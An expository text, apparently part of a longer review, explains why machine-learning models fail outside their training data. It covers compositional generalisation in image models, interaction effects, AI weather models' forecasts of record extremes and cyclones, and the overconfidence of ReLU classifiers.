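Training on more images of the same combinations does little to help a model with new ones. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the number of images separately from the variety of combinations. They used two attributes with *n* possible values each, and let each value appear in training with only *k* values of the other. With three colours, three shapes and *k* = 1, each colour goes with exactly one shape. This is the spurious correlation from the first study, without the 1% of counterexamples.

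In that setting, accuracy was 60 to 80 percentage points lower on unseen pairs than on familiar ones, and using four times as many images did not eliminate the difference. Accuracy often fell much more for some attributes than for others. With *k* = 2, accuracy at recognising handwritten digits fell by about 78 points when the digits appeared in new colours. But in every data set, there was at least one attribute for which accuracy fell by only 3 to 17 points in new pairs.

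Accuracy rose when the training data contained more values or more pairings. Uselis and colleagues describe three phases. When training covered less than about 10% of the pairings, the model's internal features did not reliably distinguish the attributes. With moderate coverage, the features contained the necessary information, but the model applied it to unseen pairings only part of the time. Above about 75% coverage, accuracy on unseen pairings exceeded 90% for most data sets.

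The last phase coincided with a change in the network's *representations*, the lists of numbers it computes from an image before choosing an answer. Representations are *linearly factored* when the list for a combination is the sum of one list for each part:

u(red square) = u(red) + u(square)

A missing combination then follows from others by addition and subtraction:

u(blue square) = u(blue circle) − u(red circle) + u(red square)

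The contributions of "red" and "circle" cancel, leaving "blue" plus "square". Uselis and colleagues prove that if representations have this form, two combinations per value are enough to train a classifier that gets all the others right. With ten colours and ten shapes, a classifier trained on 20 pairings would get the other 80 right. The proof also requires the lists for different values to be sufficiently independent of one another, and the 20 pairings to link all the values in a single chain. If five of the colours appeared only with five of the shapes, and the other five colours only with the other five shapes, no subtraction would connect the two groups.

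Real models meet the condition only partly. In networks trained from scratch, sums of parts explained more than 80% of the variation in representations only after training had covered more than about 75% of the pairings. By the time these networks had the structure that makes two pairings sufficient, few pairings were left to predict.

Pre-trained models can already have some of this structure. Uselis and colleagues tested several, including CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions, and DINOv2, which Meta trained on images without labels. They used two pairings per value and assumed the representations were linearly factored. The best model exceeded 90% on at least one attribute in every data set. CLIP was strongest on colour and DINOv2 on shape, size and orientation, but neither was perfect.

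### Why CLIP copes with new pairs of objects

CLIP does much better at finding objects in ordinary photographs. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP models on photographs from two standard captioned collections, using only those whose objects each occurred in a model's training data but never all together. Given a caption, the models found the right photograph about as often for these new combinations as for known ones. The gap was slightly larger when they had to find the right caption for a photograph.

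How often each object appeared in training predicted success on the new combinations. Wiedemer and colleagues summarised these counts with the geometric mean:

f_avg = (f₁ · f₂ · … · fₙ)^(1/n)

If one object appears in a million training images and another in 100, the geometric mean is 10,000. Adding 100 images of the rare object raises the mean to about 14,100, while the same increase would take another million images of the common object. This is why Wiedemer and colleagues call under-represented objects the bottleneck. But that term overstates the limit, because in the formula enough images of one object can fully make up for a shortage of the other. This pair gets the same score as two objects that appear in 10,000 images each.

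Some of the combinations counted as new may have appeared in the training images. The study counted an object as present in a training image only if the caption named it and an automatic tagger found it. A photograph of a dog beside a lamp, captioned "my dog", would not count as a dog with a lamp. When the task was to find a caption, 89% to 98% of the test cases qualified as new combinations, compared with 17% to 44% when the task was to find a photograph. Wiedemer and colleagues attribute the difference to background objects that captions mention inconsistently.

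Even so, there are good reasons to expect CLIP to do better than the networks trained on coloured shapes. Web photographs show a common object alongside hundreds of others, which makes it hard for a model to confuse the object with any one of them. The task is also easier to split into parts. To find a photograph of a dog and a lamp, a search engine could collect all the photographs with dogs and then discard those without lamps. Wiedemer and colleagues use this reasoning to justify multiplying the frequencies. They warn that performance may be less predictable on scenes where a model must assign the right attribute to each of several objects. For example, a search for a red cube beside a blue ball should not return a blue cube beside a red ball.

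### Which features does the answer depend on?

*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, March 2026), a theory paper, helps to reconcile these results. It describes a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using pictures whose top-left pixel is always red. The rule "name the animal" fits every training picture, but so does "name the animal if the pixel is red, and otherwise give the opposite answer". If the pixel turns yellow, the first rule still works, while the second gets every picture wrong.

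Their theorem concerns rules that use only a few of the available features. Given enough training examples, a learned rule that fits them all will also have low error on new data, as long as the features used by either it or the correct rule have the same joint distribution as in training. The other features can change in any way. The number of examples needed grows with the number of features the rules use, but only with the logarithm of the number available.

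In the shape experiments, the correct rule for naming a shape uses shape alone, so a model that had learned it would be unaffected by new colours. Models failed because their rules also used colour, and the joint distribution of shape and colour had changed. CLIP's training was less likely to make its identification of one object depend on the identity of another.

A second version of the theorem allows the training and future distributions to differ. If a situation makes up 1% of future inputs but only 0.01% of the training data, the guarantee may require at least a hundred times as many examples. If a combination of relevant features never occurs in training but is common enough in use to matter, the guarantee doesn't apply. A model may still succeed in that case, for example by using linearly factored representations, because the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

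The guarantee also allows some overall error, so a model could fail on every instance of a rare event and still meet it. To rule this out for a combination that occurs once in a million inputs, the permitted error would have to be below one in a million, and the number of examples needed grows at least in inverse proportion to the permitted error.

In all four experiments, the model could reach the right answer by identifying one part at a time, since a square is still a square on any background and a dog is still a dog beside a lamp. The experiments therefore measure how well models recognise the parts of a new combination. This limits what they show about rare compound events, which are often dangerous because the parts together have an effect that no part has alone.

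### When the combination has an effect of its own

Suppose rain alone adds *a* metres to a car's stopping distance and worn tyres alone add *b* metres. When both are present, the total extra distance is

y = a + b + c·a·b

where *c* is a constant that sets the strength of the *interaction*, the effect that exists only when both conditions hold. The training data contain rain with good tyres and worn tyres on dry roads, but never rain with worn tyres. In every example, either *a* or *b* is therefore zero, the product is zero and *c* has no influence on the answer. A model with *c* = 0 fits the data perfectly, and so does one with *c* = 0.5 or *c* = −0.1.

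A million more examples of each condition alone would not help. Because *c* has no effect on the error in any example, it stays at its initial value, or drifts to zero if the training procedure favours small parameters. A model with *c* = 0 simply adds the two effects. If the true value is 0.5, its predictions in metres are:

| Rain alone, *a* | Worn tyres alone, *b* | True extra distance | Predicted | Error |
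|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 8 | 48 | 16 | 32 |

The error is c·a·b, so it quadruples when both conditions double in severity. The model is nearly right when both conditions are mild and dangerously wrong when both are severe, but it would pass any test that used one condition at a time. If the true *c* were zero, the same model would be right everywhere, but nothing in the training data shows whether *c* is zero. A negative *c* would make the model overestimate the danger.

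With perfect measurements, a single example of both conditions together would be enough to calculate *c*. Real measurements contain errors, so mild combinations, which are the easiest to collect, are of little use for predicting severe ones. Suppose each measured distance is typically off by one metre. An example with *a* = *b* = 1 gives an estimate of *c* that is off by about 1, which becomes an error of about 64 metres in the predicted distance when *a* = *b* = 8. An example with *a* = *b* = 4 reduces that error to about four metres.

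Larger combinations can have interactions of their own. If bad brakes are added to rain and worn tyres, a training set that covers every pair of conditions can reveal the three pairwise interactions. It can still leave the outcome of all three together undetermined, because there may be an additional effect that appears only when they coincide.

The same problem affects a model that chooses between actions. In a simplified version of the crossroads example, no training image shows dark traffic lights and a police officer together. As before, dark lights alone produce scores of 4, 1 and 0 for "treat as an all-way stop", "wait" and "go". An officer's raised palm alone produces scores of 0, 2 and 0, which softmax turns into a 79% probability for "wait". Each answer is right for its condition. If the model adds the scores when both conditions appear, the totals are 4, 3 and 0, which give 72%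 to "treat as an all-way stop" and 27% to "wait".

The model has recognised the dark traffic lights and the officer correctly, but it lacks the rule that an officer's signal overrides the usual response to dark lights. To follow that rule, it would need an extra term that raises the score for "wait" when both are present. Training on more pictures of officers in different weather would make recognition more reliable but would not add that term. The developers would have to include training scenes with both conditions or build in the rule.

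## Do AI weather models fail when records are broken?

Several leading AI models understated record heat, cold and wind in tests published in April 2026. By October, a second group of researchers had shown that newer AI models forecast record heat better than the leading physics-based ensemble. Weather is the largest natural test of how models perform outside the range of their training data, because every year brings many thousands of local records to compare with forecasts. It also tests whether models have learned how variables interact, because wind, pressure and heat affect one another in a storm and a model can't forecast the storm by treating them separately.

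### Equations and examples

A physics-based forecast starts from an estimate of the current atmosphere and calculates the next state from equations for motion, heat and moisture. The usual benchmark is HRES, a single high-resolution forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ECMWF also runs an *ensemble* of about 50 forecasts that start from slightly different states. The forecast probability of an event is the share of these forecasts that show it, so if 10 of 50 exceed 40 °C, the probability is 20%.

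A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network M that turns one state of the atmosphere into the next:

x(t + Δt) = M(x(t))

The step Δt is usually 6 or 12 hours, and the model forecasts further ahead by using its own output as the next input. Most such models learn from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physical model. What a network learned from past weather may not hold at temperatures that nobody has recorded, even though the laws of motion still do.

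### Taking the strong storms out

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) controlled what a model had seen. They retrained FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, on different selections from the years 1979 to 2015:

- all the data;
- the data without any moment when air pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hPa, which removed nearly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5 and a quarter of the examples;
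- a set of the same reduced size that kept every strong cyclone;
- the data without strong cyclones in the Western Pacific only, or in the North Atlantic only.

The researchers trained five copies of the model on each selection of training data and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, running each forecast from 51 slightly different starting states. They defined Category 5 as a pressure below 970 hPa at the cyclone's centre, where lower pressure means a stronger storm.

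For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all forecasts from the models trained on strong cyclones fell below 970 hPa, although about a day late. The models trained without strong cyclones first forecast that Lee would weaken, and then kept it above 980 hPa for the full five days. They did the same across the 20 storms. When a forecast began with a cyclone stronger than any in the training data, the model weakened it towards the intensities in that data. A few runs reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable.

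Users would have had no other warning, because these models forecast ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the strong cyclones about as well as the other models did.

The reduced training set included many pressures below 988 hPa, because winter storms outside the tropics often reach them, but it lacked the combination of such low pressure with tropical cyclone dynamics. Winter storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones run on heat from condensing water, and their winds rise much more steeply as pressure falls. A range check on global pressure would therefore have classified a Category 5 cyclone as familiar.

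Training on strong cyclones in one ocean did help models forecast them in another. Models trained without strong cyclones from only one basin still forecast intensification there, often to well below 970 hPa. For 3 of 13 Western Pacific storms, the model trained without strong cyclones from that ocean matched the model trained on all the data. So an event that is unprecedented in one region can still be within a model's training distribution if the training data include the same kind of event elsewhere.

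Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to share the limitation because those models learn in much the same way, but they tested only one early model on one kind of event. Training 25 copies of a newer model would take far more computing power.

### A year of broken records

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) left the training data unchanged and looked for events outside its range. They found the highest and lowest values in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for each calendar month in each land grid cell (about 25 km across) outside Antarctica. The weather in 2020 broke these records 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 times for cold and 53,345 times for wind. A single heatwave can account for thousands of these cases because it covers many cells and lasts for days.

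They compared HRES with three AI models, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi. Over the whole year, GraphCast and Fuxi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times (the time between issuing a forecast and the moment it describes), and all three AI models forecast wind better. For record-breaking events, HRES was more accurate than all three at almost every lead time, with the largest difference in forecasts a few days ahead or less. The pattern was the same in 2018.

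The AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event broke the record. A ceiling on the forecasts would produce this pattern. If a model never forecasts more than 40 °C in some place, it will be 1 degree too low on a 41 °C day and 6 degrees too low on a 46 °C day. Zhang and colleagues describe the ceiling as soft. The models also forecast too few records.

The AI models also tended to miss the same records. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models learned the same biases from their common training data. Agreement between two of these models is therefore weaker evidence that a forecast is right than agreement between two independent models would be.

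All these events are extreme in a single variable. A day with an unprecedented combination of heat and wind doesn't count if neither sets a record on its own, although it may be just as far from anything in the training data.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring forecasts only on days when a record was broken can favor exaggerated forecasts over honest ones, a problem statisticians call the *forecaster's dilemma*. Someone who predicts a record every day will score well on those days because the test leaves out all the false alarms.

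As one check, Zhang and colleagues reported errors on all days, which showed that HRES didn't exaggerate in general. They also weighed precision (avoiding false alarms) against recall (not missing records), shifting each model's forecasts up or down by a multiple of their usual variation. HRES still had the better trade-off. Finally, they selected events by forecast instead of outcome, using cases where both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast predicted a record. HRES did better there too, but on a much smaller set of events.

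### What a squared-error forecast aims at

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, object that the comparison is between two different kinds of forecast. HRES gives one possible outcome. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi also give a single forecast each, but Wessel and colleagues describe such models as trained to minimise squared error. The forecast that minimises squared error is the *conditional mean*, the average of all the outcomes that are possible given what is known. GraphCast was trained this way, but Pangu-Weather and Fuxi were trained to minimise absolute error, for which the best forecast is the median, the middle of the possible outcomes.

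Suppose that what forecasters know on Monday leaves two possibilities for Thursday. On 75 of 100 such Thursdays the temperature reaches 30 °C, and on the other 25 it reaches 40 °C, which breaks the record of 38 °C. The conditional mean is

0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 40 = 32.5 °C

which is a temperature that never occurs. A single run of a perfect physical model would show 30 °C three times out of four and 40 °C once. Over the 100 Thursdays, the two forecasts would compare as follows, with typical error measured as the square root of the average squared error:

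| Forecast | Records forecast | Typical error, all days | Typical error, record days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional mean | 0 | 4.3 °C | 7.5 °C |
| Single physical run | 25 | 6.1 °C | 8.7 °C |

Both forecasts are based on the same knowledge. The mean has the lower error overall but never predicts a record, while the physical run predicts the right number of records, though only about 6 of its 25 fall on the right days. Squared-error training should therefore produce too few forecast records, even in a model with perfect knowledge of extremes. Absolute-error training would do the same here, since the median is 30 °C. Error should also grow somewhat with the margin by which a record is broken, because the largest margins tend to occur on days that turned out hotter than anyone could foresee.

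The averaging argument doesn't explain why HRES had a smaller typical error than GraphCast on record days, since the single run in the table has the larger one. HRES must therefore have done better than a random pick from the possible outcomes. Wessel and colleagues found that on record days HRES was above the average of ECMWF's own ensemble more than 80% of the time. They attribute this to a single run not shrinking towards the mean, but a run with no extra information would be above the average only about half the time. Part of the reason may be that HRES had a grid spacing of 9 km in 2022, against 18 km for the ensemble. The averaging argument also doesn't fit well with the AI models lagging most at short lead times, when the possible outcomes are closest together and averaging them should matter least.

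AI weather models' errors on record-breaking events aren't entirely due to those events being absent from the training data. The operational version of GraphCast underestimated the records set in 2020, even though it had trained on ECMWF data from 2016 to 2021.

### Ensemble against ensemble

Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing probabilistic forecasts with each other. Wessel and colleagues tested two Google AI models that produce ensembles, the operational version of GenCast (56 members) and its successor, WeatherNext 2 (64 members). They compared both with ECMWF's 50-member ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022. They also included a version of the ECMWF ensemble with a standard statistical correction, which shifts its average and adjusts its spread at each location to fit past errors.

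The *Brier score* for a yes-or-no event is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. In the Thursday example, an ensemble that always gives a 25% chance of a record averages 0.19, never predicting a record averages 0.25, and trusting a single run averages 0.375. Exaggerating the chance of a record doesn't improve the average, because the score also includes the days without a record.

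For temperature itself, the usual measure is the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS):

CRPS = average |member − outcome| − ½ · average |member − other member|

The first term penalises the members' distance from the observed value. The second rewards spread among the members, so bunching them around one guess does not improve the score. With a single member, the score is the absolute error.

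For forecasts of record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% better than the ECMWF ensemble's. GenCast's was 21% better than the ECMWF ensemble's, and the corrected ECMWF ensemble's was 14% better. The AI models scored better at every lead time from 12 hours to five days. They were also well calibrated on these events. Records occurred about 0.97 times as often as WeatherNext 2 predicted, and 1.48 times as often as the ECMWF ensemble predicted.

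Depending on lead time, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every member of the ECMWF ensemble. The share was 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for GenCast. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature exceeded all 50 ECMWF members, even in the forecast made 12 hours earlier, while the AI ensembles gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed value.

This comparison overstates the physical ensemble's weakness. It considers only days with records, so it has the flaw of the forecaster's dilemma, and the corrected ECMWF ensemble did just as well on it, at 9% to 16%. Much of the physical ensemble's trouble was therefore a bias and a narrow spread that a simple formula could correct. The correction went too far, though, and records then occurred only 0.72 times as often as forecast. The AI models kept their lead on the Brier score, which accounts for such false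 alarms.

Wessel and colleagues studied only heat. Nobody in this exchange has repeated the ensemble comparison for record cold or record wind, where Zhang and colleagues also found that the AI models performed worse.

### Whose record is it?

Whether a record was broken depends on which reconstruction of the weather is used. Wessel and colleagues mainly used HRES-fc0, the estimate of the current weather from which each HRES forecast starts. Measured against earlier records in ERA5, HRES-fc0 contained 795,818 cases of record heat in 2022. ERA5 itself contained 622,799, and only 317,268 cases appeared in both. HRES-fc0 has a finer grid that resolves mountains and coasts ERA5 smooths over, so some of its records are due more to the switch between data sets than to the weather.

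This matters because Google had fine-tuned both AI models on HRES-fc0, so they may have learned its peculiarities, and reproducing those would count as predicting records. When Wessel and colleagues scored the same forecasts against ERA5, the advantage became inconsistent. The ECMWF ensemble had the better Brier score for records at a lead time of three days, when it is night over most land, and the AI models had the better score at three and a half days, when it is daytime.

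The models were also tested against thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations, with each record defined by the station's own history. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half, and GenCast improved it by 7% and 16%. This is the most convincing evidence for the AI models because neither had trained directly on station readings, but the advantage is smaller than in the headline figures. All the ensembles still missed many of the records. About half of the station records were higher than every AI member's forecast, compared with 62% to 63% for the ECMWF ensemble. Some of those misses are unavoidable because a thermometer at one spot can read higher than the average of a 25 km cell.

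### Had the models already seen the test year?

A record is no test of extrapolation if the model trained on it. The dates for the models in these studies are as follows:

| Model | Training data up to | Test year | Was the test year unseen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet, retrained | 2015 | 2018–2023 | Yes |
| Pangu-Weather, Fuxi | 2017 | 2020 | Yes |
| GraphCast | 2019 | 2020 | Yes |
| GraphCast, operational | 2021 | 2020 | No |
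| GenCast, operational | 2021 | 2022 | Yes |
| WeatherNext 2 | Not stated for the 2022 forecasts | 2022 | Unclear |

GenCast's developers explain in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) that Google produced each year of the GenCast archive with a model fine-tuned only on data up to the start of that year.

The same paper introduces the research model behind WeatherNext 2. Alet and colleagues used 2022 as their validation year, comparing designs by how well they forecast it. They then trained the final model on data that included 2022 and tested it on 2023. Google offers WeatherNext 2 forecasts from 2022 onwards, but its documentation gives no training cut-off for them, and its data catalogue identifies their source only as an operational version derived from the research model. Even if that version was not trained on 2022 data,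 the year influenced its design.

The main conclusion doesn't depend on WeatherNext 2, since GenCast also beat the physical ensemble and had not been trained on data from 2022. Wessel and colleagues also tested a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 data up to 2018. On record heat in 2020, the year for which Zhang and colleagues counted records, this version clearly outperformed the ECMWF ensemble when scored against ERA5, but it did worst of all the models when scored against HRES-fc0. Scoring against ERA5 puts the ECMWF ensemble at a disadvantage, so GenCast's lead on that measure is probably exaggerated.

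Both studies measured records against the years 1979 to 2017, but GenCast's training data ran to 2021, so some of the 2022 records were not new to the model. For example, Paris counts as a record in the July 2022 heatwave, but it had been hotter in July 2019, and GenCast had trained on that summer. A model can also learn about an event from its equivalent elsewhere, as the cyclone experiment showed. Wessel and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out a weakness in extrapolation, but the results do show that any such weakness did not make the AI forecasts of record heat worse than the physical ones.

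### When the danger lies in the combination

Most of this evidence concerns one variable at a time, whereas the harm from a compound event depends on several. *Validating Deep Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (Pasche, Wider and colleagues, 2025) compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet with HRES on three disasters. In the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, the AI models were about as accurate as HRES at individual places but less accurate over the whole region and period. The AI models forecast the 2021 North American winter storm, which combined cold and wind, substantially better than HRES. For the 2023 humid heatwave in South Asia, they didn't supply all the variables needed to assess the risk to health. With a substitute for the missing humidity, they underestimated the highest danger levels over Bangladesh.

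Three events are too few to show which approach is better. These models also all give a single answer, which creates a further difficulty for compound measures. In the stopping-distance formula, for example, two conditions *a* and *b* add an extra effect proportional to *a* × *b*. Suppose that both are 0 or both are 4, with equal probability. A model that forecasts each mean perfectly gives 2 and 2, whose product is 4, but the true average of the product is 8. Averaging each condition separately has removed their tendency to peak together. An ensemble can keep it, because each member contains both variables and the user can calculate the product for each member before averaging.

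This works only if each ensemble member combines the variables realistically. An ensemble that treated two towns in the path of one storm as independent would predict floods in both at once far too rarely. WeatherNext 2 was at risk of this fault because its training scored each variable at each location separately, and a model can do well on that score while getting every combination wrong. Alet and colleagues give a likely reason why it avoided the fault. When one network makes several forecasts from the same starting state, they differ only because of 32 random numbers at each step, which influence all 87 million output values at once. The easiest way to get every location right is therefore to get the relationships between locations right too. Across all weather, its forecasts of wind speed, which depend on two separately predicted components, were on average 4.8% better than GenCast's.

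Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI forecast the extremes?*, examined such connections in 178 tropical cyclones from years after each model's training period. They scored each forecast of a cyclone's position by turning the ensemble members' positions into a smooth probability map and reading off the value at the cyclone's actual position. In 2025, WeatherNext 2 scored higher than the ECMWF ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms, and GenCast did so for 78%. On average, WeatherNext 2's score was about two and a half times the ECMWF ensemble's.

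The map uses only members that contain the storm. WeatherNext 2 also did better at producing the storm, with a matching cyclone in 79% of its members, compared with 66% for the ECMWF ensemble. But Chalumeau and colleagues selected storms that occurred, so their test doesn't measure how often the models forecast cyclones that never formed.

The AI models were less successful at forecasting cyclone strength. WeatherNext 2 and GenCast both underestimated peak winds at short and medium lead times, while the ECMWF ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. Their ensemble members were also too similar, and the actual wind too often exceeded every member's forecast. So the good calibration that Wessel and colleagues found for record heat did not extend to cyclone winds.

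The training data may be partly responsible. ERA5 understates the winds in cyclones, and the storms in both AI models resembled those in ERA5 more than those in HRES-fc0, even after fine-tuning on HRES-fc0. A model trained on storms that are too weak will forecast storms that are too weak, even if the training data includes many of them. Google DeepMind (2026) has since trained a cyclone model on observed records of nearly 5,000 storms as well as on global weather data. It reports that the model's forecasts of track, intensity and wind structure for 2023 and 2024 were on average as accurate as forecasts that other leading models made a day later.

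A model that makes a storm's winds too weak can still get the relationship between wind and pressure right. To test this, Chalumeau and colleagues ranked the wind speeds and central pressures within each data set and compared only the ranks, which removes any overall bias in strength. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.83 for WeatherNext 2, −0.84 for GenCast and −0.88 for HRES-fc0, so deeper storms had stronger winds almost as consistently in the AI models as in HRES-fc0. But one correlation over all storms is weak evidence about the most extreme ones, as in the earlier example of tail dependence between rain and wind.

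It is also a lenient test, because the ranks would be the same if every wind were 20% too weak. Sun and colleagues applied a stricter one to FourCastNet. Above the layer of air near the ground, the wind speed V at distance r from a cyclone's centre should approximately satisfy

g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f · V

The left side is the inward pull of the pressure field, where g is gravity and Z is the height at which the air has a given pressure. The right side is the outward effects of the storm's rotation and the Earth's, where f depends on latitude. ERA5's cyclones satisfied this balance. FourCastNet's did not within about 200 km of the centre, and the version trained on every strong cyclone was no closer to balance than the version trained on none. It had learned to forecast how deep a cyclone would become, but not the wind that balances a cyclone of that depth.

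## Why do models stay confident where they have no evidence?

A classifier calculates its confidence from the same scores it uses to choose its answer. Training corrects those scores only on the training examples, so the classifier can be wrong but still confident where it has no examples. Several mechanisms can cause this, and they affect different kinds of input. Confidence sometimes falls on unusual inputs, but this is less reassuring than it seems.

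### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Aleatoric* uncertainty arises when more than one answer fits the input and more training data would not settle which is right. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and the right data would reduce it. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) illustrates both with a network trained on handwritten digits. The network should have aleatoric uncertainty about a stroke halfway between a 1 and a 7, and epistemic uncertainty about a picture of clothing.

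A softmax classifier can learn to express the first kind of uncertainty. If 60% of such strokes in the training data are 1s, predicting 1 with a probability of 60% gives the lowest average loss. Training doesn't calibrate the probabilities for clothing in this way, because the training data contain no clothing. A single probability also can't show which kind of uncertainty it reflects, since 50% could come from a thousand examples that split evenly or from no examples at all.

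### Scores that grow with distance

Many networks use a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each unit in the network is therefore either on or off. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network only multiplies and adds, so the score for each answer *k* is a linear function of the input:

f_k(x) = v_k · x + a_k

The patterns divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, each with its own values of *v* and *a*.

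Now multiply an input x by a steadily growing factor α. This traces a straight line outwards. The regions are convex, so the line can't leave one and come back to it, and because there are finitely many, it must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on, the gap between the highest score and any other is

gap = α · (v₁ − v₂) · x + (a₁ − a₂)

The first part grows in proportion to α and the second part stays fixed. With two possible answers, softmax turns the gap between their scores into a confidence of 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)). A gap of 2 gives 88%. Stretching the input until the gap is 10 gives 99.995%, although the stretching adds no evidence.

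*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 100% as an input moves farther from the training data in almost any direction, under a mild condition that ordinary trained networks should meet. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to improve calibration, doesn't prevent this. If the constant is 5, the input has to go about five times as far to reach the same confidence. The problem comes from the network's design, since the paper also proves that, far from the data, a classifier whose scores depend on closeness to the training examples approaches equal probabilities for all answers.

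One test of the theorem multiplied the pixel values of random noise until each network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for three networks trained on colour photographs.

A camera can't record a pixel eight times brighter than white, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. But even when the stretched values were cut back to the permitted range, the networks still gave more than 95% confidence to nearly all of these images, so high confidence on meaningless inputs doesn't require an infinite distance. Most of the pixels in such an image may be saturated, however, unlike those in a photograph of a wet crossroads. The geometric argument applies more directly to measurements without a fixed upper limit, such as rainfall.

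Some networks limit this growth with *layer normalisation*, which rescales the numbers in a layer to a fixed average and spread. A tenfold larger input then no longer makes everything after that layer ten times larger. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) shows that in idealised networks of infinite width, at least one such layer keeps the expected output bounded at any distance from the data. Without one, some training sets lead to unbounded outputs. In the paper's experiments on simple curves, small networks without layer normalisation continued whatever trend they had at the edge of the data, while those with it levelled off.

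A bounded output can still be an overconfident one. If the gap levels off at 10, confidence levels off at 99.995%.

### Features the model never learned

A network can also be overconfident close to its training data if it ignores whatever makes an input unusual. Training rewards any feature that separates the known answers. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use the term *shortcut learning* for cases where a model learns a rule that does well on standard tests but fails in more demanding conditions.

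The simplest example in "Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" is a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when the positions changed. It had learned to use position instead of shape. Both rules fitted the training pictures, and so did counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller.

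A network's last layer receives only the features that earlier layers have extracted. If a star in a moon's usual corner produces the same features as a moon, the network gives it the same scores and the same confidence. No later calculation on those features alone can tell the star from the moon.

In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Kwark and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in medical imaging. They imaged the same slices of prostate tissue in colour, after staining, and in infrared, which carries more chemical information. A standard network detected tumours with 84% accuracy in the stained images but only 76% in the infrared ones. A network trained on artificial "stained" images generated from the infrared ones reached 83%, so the infrared images did contain the necessary information.

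The infrared network relied almost entirely on average chemical composition, which was enough to classify most of the training images. When the researchers removed all spatial detail from the images and retrained the networks, the infrared network's accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point, compared with more than 20 points for the stained-tissue network.

The infrared network's confidence also differed more from its accuracy, by 16 percentage points on average compared with 11 for the stained-image network. It did worse on all 11 measures of epistemic uncertainty that Oh and colleagues tried. They suggest that unusual cases often differ in structure, such as the shape of glands, while their colour stays much the same. A network that barely represents structure would then produce ordinary features for an unusual case.

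According to the *familiarity hypothesis*, even when a classifier's confidence falls on a new kind of object, it falls mainly because familiar features are missing, not because the network has detected anything new. If so, the classifier may mistake a familiar object half hidden behind a lorry for a new one, because some of its features are hidden. Its scores can also stay high when a new object appears next to a familiar one, because all the familiar features are still there.

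New objects that share most of their features with known ones should be especially hard to recognize as new. Classifiers tend to confidently mistake such objects for known ones, which *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the "familiarity trap".

Pearce and colleagues compared this explanation with the geometric one on standard image benchmarks. The geometric explanation predicts that unfamiliar images given high confidence will have features far from those of any training image, while the missing-feature explanation predicts that their features will overlap with those of the training images. Overlap accounted for more of the failures. Pre-trained networks had less overlap, probably because they had more features available to tell the images apart.

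### What the loss function leaves out

The usual loss for a classifier is −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the correct answer. The loss is 0.105 at 90% and 0.010 at 99%, so training continues to reward higher confidence after the answer is right. One way to raise confidence is to double every parameter in the last layer, which doubles every gap between scores. With two classes, doubling a gap of 2 raises the confidence from 88% to 98.2%.

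That change affects the model's predictions for all inputs, including those with no training examples. The loss has no term for inputs that never occur in training, so it doesn't increase if the change makes the model more overconfident on them. Developers often limit the growth by adding a penalty on large parameters. Hein and colleagues used such a penalty in all their networks, but the networks were still overconfident.

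They then tried adding the missing term. During training, they showed each network noise images along with the real ones and penalised it for confidence on the noise. In a stricter version, they first adjusted each noise image to make the network as confident as possible. The table gives the average confidence of a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

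| Images shown to the classifier | Ordinary training | Penalty on noise | Penalty on adjusted noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| New images of its own ten classes | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Objects from 100 other classes | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
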